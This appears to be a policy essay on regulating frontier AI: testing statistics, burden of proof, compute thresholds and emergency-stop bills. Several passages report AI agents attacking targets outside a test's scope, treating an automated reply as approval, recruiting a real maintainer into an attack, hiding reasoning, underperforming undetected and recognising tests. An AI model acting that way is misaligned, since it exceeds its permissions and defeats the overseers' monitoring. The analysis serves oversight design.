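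OpenAI's system card gives a second set of figures for AISI's evaluation, which show that instructions mattered too. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% in the other account, probably because the two sets of runs used different conditions. The clearer instructions prevented about 97% of the attacks in this comparison, so a duty to state the scope of a security test looks worthwhile and easy to meet.

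Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated that as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule requiring human approval would therefore need a control outside the model, like the gateway in the first section's example.

### The biology trial

Testing for biological misuse is harder because the harm depends partly on what people can do in a laboratory. The paper *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

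Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. By a standard approximation, the true effect of AI on the completion rate could be anywhere from a 9-point decrease to a 6-point increase. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work. It can't rule out a smaller effect, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

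The result doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice, or what any model can do for someone with laboratory training. The British government said in its December 2025 release that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Both findings can be true, because help with single steps may not get a beginner through the whole process. A regulator could reasonably cite the trial as evidence against a costly limit on models from mid-2025, but not as proof that later models are safe.

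### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed Astra in a simulated research task where it could falsify data. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. The formula above would put its failure rate below 0.015%. But Apollo did not regard the low rates it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting.

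If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects a grader to check its work, or it may attack a target because it thinks the target isn't real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain tests. If Astra attacked only when it correctly identified a simulation, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger.

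A model can also mistake real surroundings for a simulation. In a cyber test that AISI ran with live internet access in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade a real software maintainer to help its attack. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. AISI also notes that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped. So an attack in a simulation is still a reason for concern, even if the model said it was in one.

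OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Signs that Astra suspected a test appeared in 9.6% of its replayed runs, far fewer than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than an invented scenario can give, although it concerns the work of OpenAI's own staff.

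Researchers can count a model's suspicions only if it writes them down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When instructed to underperform on a test, Astra could do so without triggering monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. No one reported Astra doing this unprompted, but the result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly.

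METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR would worry that those models had learned to hide them. A regulator should therefore be cautious about lifting a limit only because a new model's test record is cleaner, and would also want evidence from the model's work outside tests.

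### Must the developer show safety, or the regulator show danger?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. For Astra's 2 attacks in 500 samples, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Suppose a law restricts agents whose failure rate is 1% or more. Astra's true rate could be above or below that threshold, so the agent is restricted if the developer must show safety and unrestricted if the regulator must show danger.

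There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer. It has the model, the records and the staff who know both. If the regulator had the burden, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

The main objection is that danger is much easier to prove than safety. AISI needed a dozen runs to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve Zero Energy, while showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes 30,000 runs without a failure. At $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 about $5 million. A frontier developer could afford either, but a university or a small company might not be able to.

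A law could reflect this asymmetry by dividing the burden of proof. The regulator would first have to show, with a modest number of runs, that a model has a specified dangerous ability. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for the proposed use. Developers of weaker models would have little to prove, and developers of dangerous models could not benefit from uncertainty about their safeguards. Emergency orders need a separate standard.

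Developers could meet their part of the burden of proof with a safety case. For an internal hacking test, the main claim might be that the agents will not damage any outside system. The developer would divide that claim into parts and give evidence for each. It might argue that the agents can't escape the test network, that they don't try to, or that monitors would stop them in time.

AISI has published a template for the first kind of argument, that a model is unable to cause the harm in question. After Zero Energy, a developer could hardly argue this for a model like Astra in cybersecurity. The developer would have to rely on evidence about the model's tendencies and its safeguards. That evidence is less certain, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and attackers may find new ways around the safeguards.

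A safety case makes the developer state its assumptions so that others can challenge them, but those assumptions may still be false. In June, before the July break-in, OpenAI could have written an honest and convincing safety case based on the isolation that later failed. The regulator would need its own experts to look for flaws the developer had missed, and a rule that the case lapses if anyone finds one.

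### When is a limit worth its cost?

A simple rule connects the evidence to the decision. A limit is worth imposing when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm over a given period without the limit, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the expected loss that the limit would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the limit over the same period. All the dollar figures and probabilities below are illustrative.

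Suppose a cyberattack would cause $10 billion in losses, and a limit costing $80 million would halve the expected loss.

- If *p* is 1%, the expected benefit is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $50 million, so the limit fails.
- If *p* is 3%, the expected benefit is $150 million, so the limit passes.

The break-even probability is $80 million ÷ $5 billion, or 1.6%. Officials would only need to know whether *p* is above or below that figure.

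*p* depends on the failure rate measured in a test, but also on how many tasks agents carry out and how often a stray action causes the $10 billion loss. Suppose that agents carry out 100,000 security tasks a year and that each stray action has a 0.2% chance of causing the loss. A failure rate of 0.01% would then mean ten stray actions a year and a *p* of about 2%, which is above the break-even point. Even 30,000 clean runs could not rule out that failure rate. After only 300 clean runs, there could still be a thousand stray actions a year, so officials would learn almost nothing about *p*.

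The value of *r* also needs testing. OpenAI's policy on asking for approval cut harmful outcomes by 57% with one model and 12% with another. If those reductions applied in the example, then at a *p* of 3% the limit would be worth $171 million with the first model and $36 million with the second. If the limit cost $80 million, its benefit would exceed its cost only with the first model.

Weak evidence can still justify a cheap limit. A milder alternative to the $80 million limit might cost $10 million and prevent 40% of the expected loss. At a *p* of 1%, its benefit would be $40 million, so it would be justified even though the stronger limit was not. Officials should compare all the available limits and choose the one with the largest benefit after costs.

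Officials can also use the rule to estimate the value of better testing. If they think 1% and 3% are equally likely, the average is 2%, and imposing the $80 million limit brings an expected net gain of $20 million. If they could learn from a test which figure was right, they would impose the limit only in the 3% case. The expected net gain would then rise to $35 million, so the test would be worth up to $15 million.

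Some critics would reject the rule for the worst disasters, since nobody can put a reliable price on thousands of deaths and a small error in a tiny probability can reverse the result. Safety engineers sometimes set an absolute goal instead, such as Ziosi and colleagues' example that no single failure may cause loss of life. An absolute goal doesn't require a price on deaths, but it ignores the cost of meeting it. A regulator could use absolute goals for a few catastrophic outcomes and the rule for the rest, and should publish its estimates in either case so that others can challenge them.

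### Who could run the tests?

Developers run most tests because they have the models first, but they have a stake in the results. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI have security expertise and no product to sell, but their agreements with developers are voluntary. Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Irregular add capacity, but they depend on the developer for access.

The access that METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what a serious test requires. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. Testers need the final model to measure the safeguards, the version without guardrails to measure ability, and the reasoning to look for signs that the model detected the test. They also need enough time and computing power to make a failure informative. To test a company's internal practices, they would also need its incident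 records and the right to question its staff.

Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the company could legally have blocked any based on non-public information. It warns against treating such an evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government that based a binding limit on private tests would need a law guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to report what they find.

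*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's own statements and examines the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for standard contracts, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do such audits, but these precautions would restrict those organisations too.

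The rules on isolation, monitoring and stopping discussed in the previous section should apply to government testers as well as to developers. In AISI's July incident, its staff had switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure their full ability and left internet access on for realism. They later found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs. AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but makes the simulation easier for a model to recognise.

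## How can limits be revised as the technology changes?

Developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so the models that fall below a fixed training-compute threshold become more capable over time. Governments can revise a limit in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

### Why compute thresholds age

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. A capability that takes *C* operations to train today will take this many after *t* years:

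*C* / *g*^*t*

The table starts from 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. If *g* is 3, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model that only just counts as frontier in California today and stay below the EU's lower threshold. The leading developers would still be above both thresholds because their training runs keep growing, but developers a year or two behind them would escape.

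Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, but bases this on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly reductions in training compute from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho also guesses about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that his answer may be somewhat arbitrary.

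The data are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because models reach the top scores on most benchmarks before anyone can trace a long trend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants frontier development to stop, published one of the highest estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. This is close to measuring how little compute a follower needs to catch up, which is what a legislator needs to know, but the figure of 60 depends on how the author weighted the trend lines.

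Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute. If so, a developer that stayed below a fixed threshold would improve more slowly than the table implies.

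I would not base a law on that hope. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Ho points out that the paper also leaves out better training data, which he thinks explains much of the progress. A developer that is behind can get such data from a stronger model through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

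A fixed threshold can also become too low. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year and chips keep getting cheaper, so more companies will cross 10^26 operations with models that are ordinary by then. A threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall over time, while one meant to cover only the few leading developers has to rise. If a statute doesn't make clear which purpose its threshold serves, the regulator has no basis for choosing a new number.

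In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became useless, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) therefore advises lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold.

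### What a capability threshold would change

A threshold based on what a model can do would not become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the law covers any model that can carry out a certain cyberattack, it applies whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^23. An early version of the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 took this approach, and would also have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024.

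Such a threshold is harder to apply. A developer would have to predict before training starts how the finished model will perform, and a court might have to decide whether the prediction was reasonable. Tests also go out of date. Two models have now solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so a regulator using it to rank the leading models would already need a harder one.

Another option is a definition that updates automatically. American chemicals law requires permission to make any "new" substance, meaning one that isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. *Legal Considerations* describes how a similar rule could cover AI models that regulators don't yet understand and stop covering them as regulators become familiar with them. This avoids the need to forecast *g*. But a regulator may understand a model well and still consider it dangerous, so this definition would suit a duty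 to submit models for testing better than a limit on their use.

Combining a compute or spending threshold with test results seems most workable. The threshold could determine who has to test, since developers know their compute and spending in advance, and the test results could determine who faces a limit. The threshold would still need lowering from time to time, but an error in it would matter less, because a developer that crossed it would have to pay only for the tests.

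### Who has to act?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law under authority from the legislature. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. They have three months to object under Article 97(6), and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission has this authority for five years from 1 August 2024, and Article 97(2) renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

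A US agency usually has to use the notice-and-comment process described in the first section, which takes several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds several more months. If the process took 18 months, a compute threshold that was right on the day of the proposal would be about 5 times too high when it took effect if *g* is 3, and about 32 times too high if *g* is 10. The agency could allow for this by choosing a threshold that would be right on the date the rule is expected to take effect. Congress could also set a deadline for the final rule, shorten the comment period or waive the White House review.

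The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep the decision in Congress. It would ban the release of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, which requires both houses and normally the president's signature. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee on 29 September 2025.

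If Congress passed the bill and then never approved a new definition, the threshold would stay the same for all seven years of the programme. With *g* at 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take less than 5 × 10^22 at the end. The secretary would have to send Congress an updated plan for overseeing AI every year, including proposals for keeping up with efficiency gains, but Congress could ignore it. One advantage of the joint resolution is that a definition enacted by Congress is much harder to challenge in court than an agency's.

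In the EU, a proposed change takes effect if legislators do nothing, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would fail. Congress couldn't copy the EU's procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house may not veto an agency's decision. Congress could instead let the agency's rule take effect and rely on its existing power to overturn rules by joint resolution.

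| Route | Who has to act | Time needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission | Three to six months for objections, plus preparation | Old threshold stays; once the Commission adopts a change, it takes effect |
| US agency rule | Agency | Several months to several years | Old limit stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Energy secretary, Congress and president | No deadline | Old definition stays |
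| Scheduled review | Regulator | Set in advance | Usually, old limit stays |
| Automatic trigger | Whoever measures or tests | Immediate | Limit still changes if the statute fixes the schedule |
| Expiry date | Legislature or regulator | Set in advance | Limit or power ends |

A scheduled review requires officials to consider whether a limit still makes sense, but it doesn't ensure that they decide well or promptly. An automatic trigger changes the limit without a new decision, but someone has to choose the formula. Suppose a statute lowers a threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of 3 each year. After three years, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^24. If *g* was 10, the capability would then take only 10^23 operations, and the threshold would be 37 times too high. If *g* was 2, the threshold would be about 3.4 times too low and would cover weaker models than the legislature intended.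 A trigger tied to a test result, like the one in the first section's invented rule, avoids the need to guess *g*.

If a single limit expires after, say, two years, the regulator has to justify it again with fresh evidence, which is useful because tests go out of date so fast. Putting an expiry date on the whole power to set limits is riskier, because regulation of dangerous models could end just because a deadlocked legislature failed to renew the power.

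### A floor that may not fall

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) combined several of these methods in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, but doesn't specify the cycle's length. The updates would draw on developers' own practice, technical analysis by CAISI, independent research and government examiners' findings. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and within four business days of any material change, because that automation could make models improve faster than the standards are updated. An emergency power would cover dangers that can't wait for the next scheduled update.

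The plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle, but ARI describes no such review for the spending figure, which looks like an oversight. Efficiency gains reduce cost as well as compute, so at a *g* of 3, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years even if chips got no cheaper. A developer that spent so little would fall outside the plan even if the regulator lowered the compute threshold.

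Under ARI's plan, standards could rise from one cycle to the next but never fall below a level already set. This is meant to stop developers from backsliding, as they can when they write their own rules. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if safety research produces a better method and the public never faces "lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle".

This exception works well if officials chose the wrong safeguard. Suppose they require a person to approve each of an agent's network requests. They later find that people approve every request without reading it, while an automatic monitor catches most of the bad ones. They could replace the approvals with the monitor, because safety would improve.

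It is less clear what happens if officials overestimated the danger. Suppose they think a certain misuse has a 1% chance of happening each year, impose a limit that halves it, and accept the remaining 0.5%. Later trials show that the chance without the limit was only 0.1%. Lifting the limit would leave a risk that is a fifth of what officials accepted, but twice the 0.05% that the public faces with the limit in place. Officials can lift the limit if "safety margin" means the accepted level of risk, but must keep it, however burdensome it is, if the term means the protection people actually have.

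ARI's wording doesn't settle this. "Margins set" suggests the first reading, but ARI also says that developers may not deploy systems that "exhibit previously prohibited behavior", which could preserve a ban on behaviour that turned out to be harmless. Regulators could add areas of risk but not remove any, since the statute would list them.

A floor that can only rise also accumulates errors. Suppose nine yearly reviews each estimate the right level of strictness, with errors equally likely to be too strict or too lax. The floor ends up at the strictest of the nine estimates. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the right level. Some excess may be justified, because a standard that is too lax could do far more harm than one that is too strict. But a regulator that knew it could never loosen a standard might hesitate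 to tighten it on early evidence, when precaution is most useful.

A better rule would make loosening a limit harder than tightening it, but still possible. The statute could require the regulator to publish its evidence, get an independent panel's agreement, and confirm the finding at a second review before loosening a limit. ARI's plan would address accumulated mistakes by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it, following reviews of each part by the government's auditors. That is a long time to wait when the technology changes so quickly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only two months old in August 2017, nine years before ARI published its plan.

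### Adjusting limits like bank buffers

Bank regulators can make banks hold more capital when lending grows dangerously fast, and less when it slows. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar buffers for the models that AI developers use in-house. These buffers would consist of safety measures such as network isolation, fewer tools for the model and more independent testing.

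Mehta scores each model in three ways. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is effective training compute, *A* is autonomy and *R* is reach, the share of other systems and users the model can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours is the total time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight given to independent testers and those with fuller access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

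In Mehta's worked example, a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations as a research agent for about 400 staff. The best estimates, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, give a score of about 3.2 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the agent falls into it only because the company disclosed too little.

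Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but the company's own staff did most of the work, and each hour of theirs counts as 0.3. The weighted total is 588 hours, below the required 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The regulator therefore restricts the agent's network access, stops it from writing to the company's software pipeline, freezes its number of users and tools, and orders independent tests. These thresholds are illustrative.

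A further indicator, the Capability Surge Index, would track the whole industry. It would combine the growth of leading developers' damage scores with the results of dangerous-capability tests and progress on agent benchmarks. If the index rose quickly, the regulator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten everyone's buffers, and explain why if it declined. A model that crossed a dangerous-capability threshold fixed in advance could face tighter controls at once. In quieter periods the buffers would relax, which Mehta thinks would make the scheme more likely to survive changes of government than a permanent ratchet like ARI's.

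The damage score measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so a model's score falls whenever a rival builds a more autonomous one. If the benchmark for autonomy doubled, the upper estimate in the example would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43 and the score to 3.2 × 10^25. The agent would leave the strictest tier although nothing about it had changed. A fixed scale would measure danger better, though Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. The score also depends on "effective" compute. If that means compute adjusted for efficiency, as it does in Ho's account, then all the uncertainty about *g* affects the score too.

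Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks have done with their risk estimates, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits in response. He also concedes that the borrowed ratios could give false assurance, since AI has no balance sheet to audit and its capabilities change within weeks or months. He proposes a voluntary trial first. Nobody has yet shown that models with worse scores cause more incidents. Until someone does, regulators would do better to use the indicators to decide whom to inspect than whom to limit.

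### Broad principles or specific rules?

How often a limit needs revising depends partly on how precisely officials write it. A rule that a company must keep the agents it tests from affecting outside systems will still make sense in ten years, but a rule that staff must pause the activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert may not if agents come to do in one minute what now takes them an hour.

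*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulating AI through specific rules with regulating it through broad principles. Specific rules make it clear what companies must do and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would be safest, but they leave companies less certain of what is required and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge grows. This recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

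Regulators need to supervise developers closely under a general principle, because developers make the first judgement about what it requires. Under a general duty to test safely, for example, OpenAI's staff could still have decided not to stop the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and the regulator could have faulted them only afterwards. Officials now know enough to write a firm rule on when a test must stop, but probably not enough to prescribe how a company should train a model to behave well.

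A statute can state the aims of operating limits, since those aims rarely change. An agency can set thresholds and stopping rules, and its technical staff can update test methods within weeks. This reserves legislation, the slowest procedure, for the parts that need the least revision.

### What American law allows

Congress can let an agency revise limits, but courts will look at how Congress delegates that power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a law that lets the telecommunications regulator decide how much phone companies pay into a subsidy fund, with no numerical cap. The Court kept its long-standing test, which requires a law to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The law must make clear the general policy the agency should pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and it must give fuller guidance when the agency's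 power is greater.

The test is not hard to pass, and the Court has struck down laws for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. But a power to halt the training of frontier models would affect the whole economy, so a vague instruction to regulate AI "in the public interest" would create an unnecessary risk of the law being struck down. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*. One of them, Neil Gorsuch, had argued in 2019 that Congress must make "all the relevant policy decisions" itself and leave agencies only the details.

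The major questions doctrine is a more likely obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of an agency with power to update the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then tries to switch to a capability threshold after someone invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute. A sceptical court might rule that Congress had never clearly authorised such a large extension of the agency's authority.

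Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so even an explicit grant of power can be too narrow. If the statute lets an agency change only the number of operations, the agency can't replace the unit. Drafters would do better to be specific about the harms and the outer limits of the power, and broad about how the agency measures them. Making the whole grant as broad as possible would make the other two challenges more likely to succeed.

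An invented clause might read:

> The Office shall set by rule, and may revise, the measures that determine which developers and models this Act covers. It may use training compute, tested capability, autonomy, spending, or any other measure that better predicts the harms listed in section 2, including measures for kinds of AI that did not exist when this Act passed.

The rest of the statute would list those harms and the kinds of limit the Office may impose. It would set a deadline for each review and state whether the old limit, a stricter limit or no limit applies if the Office misses it. It would also specify what evidence the Office needs to tighten a limit and what it needs to loosen one.

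Drafters also have to decide how a revision applies to models already in use. The EU gave models on the market before August 2025 two extra years to meet its duties. Such a grace period is reasonable when companies need time to prepare documents, but if a regulator lowers a threshold because an existing model has proved dangerous, a similar period would exempt the model that prompted the change.

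## Who should be able to order an emergency stop, and with what checks?

A law can let an official stop a dangerous model at once and have a court review the order afterwards, or it can require the official to persuade a judge first. Of five detailed American proposals from 2026, only Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge to decide first. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Where the five proposals stand

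Two of them are House bills with sponsors from both parties, introduced on 23 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists new cosponsors as late as 5 October, and the bill was still in committee on 26 November. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

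Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its draft, the AEGIS Act, among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The fourth proposal is the emergency authority in ARI's August blueprint, whose routine standards the previous section described. The fifth is in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November. UA.News notes that the report's recommendations have no force until the state legislature acts.

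Semafor reported that only a rival draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz has said it addresses catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. If it covers only those risks, it would not apply to either of this year's two main cases, which both involved hacking.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | ARI blueprint | California report |
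|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior federal officials named in the statute | State officials |
| Who is covered | Companies that offer a system built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Developers at or above 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training costs | Large developers of advanced models |
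| Trigger | An incident that has happened: interference with a shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Imminent risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control | Present or imminent severe harm | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control |
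| Evidence | No standard stated | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Enough to persuade the judge, with an evaluator's assessment | "Substantial evidence" once in court | "Compelling evidence" |
| Takes effect | As soon as practicable | On delivery to the developer | When the judge orders it | At once | At once |
| Lasts | No end date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not reported | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | Until the danger passes |
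| Court review | Afterwards, if the company asks within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before the stop | Government must ask within 72 hours | Afterwards, if the company asks |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Not reported | No amount proposed | Not reported |
| Internal deployment | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

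### Official first or judge first?

The main argument for letting an official act first is speed. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a court that took three days to rule would have been too late. The main argument for starting with a judge is that a mistaken stop can do a great deal of damage, and customers can't get back the days they lost.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Other critics objected that the draft would place too high a burden of proof on the Commerce Department. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that he wants courts to act as quickly as they do on urgent workplace and chemical dangers, in a statement quoted in the blogger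 Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He accepts that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but thinks the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse.

Zvi answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an advanced AI system could be irreversible. He adds that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company, which is already close to stopping first and hearing objections later. This seems a good reason to examine the procedure before rejecting a requirement for a judge's prior approval. The delay might be a few hours if a judge were on call at night and could rule on the government's evidence alone, but it could be days if the company had to receive notice and prepare a defence.

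A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a court needs the same time to rule under either design and always rules correctly. Let *q* be the share of requested stops that are mistaken, *h* the expected daily loss from leaving a dangerous model running, and *c* the daily cost of stopping a safe one. Letting the official act first is better when

(1 − *q*) × *h* > *q* × *c*

The length of the court's delay multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't change which design is better. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $10 billion loss, so the expected daily loss, *h*, is $100 million, and a stop costs $20 million a day. Acting first is then better unless more than 83% of stops are mistaken. If the daily chance is only 0.01%, *h* falls to $1 million, and acting first becomes worse once about 5% of stops are mistaken. These figures are invented,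 but they suggest that officials should act first only when the danger is both very large and imminent.

The model leaves out the important possibility that an official who doesn't need a judge's approval will order stops on weaker grounds, which would raise *q*. How much this matters depends on how soon the official has to defend the order.

### How long before a judge looks at it?

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an emergency stop order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review within 60 days of the order. The bill has no rule on whether the court may pause the order, so the court would probably rely on its general powers.

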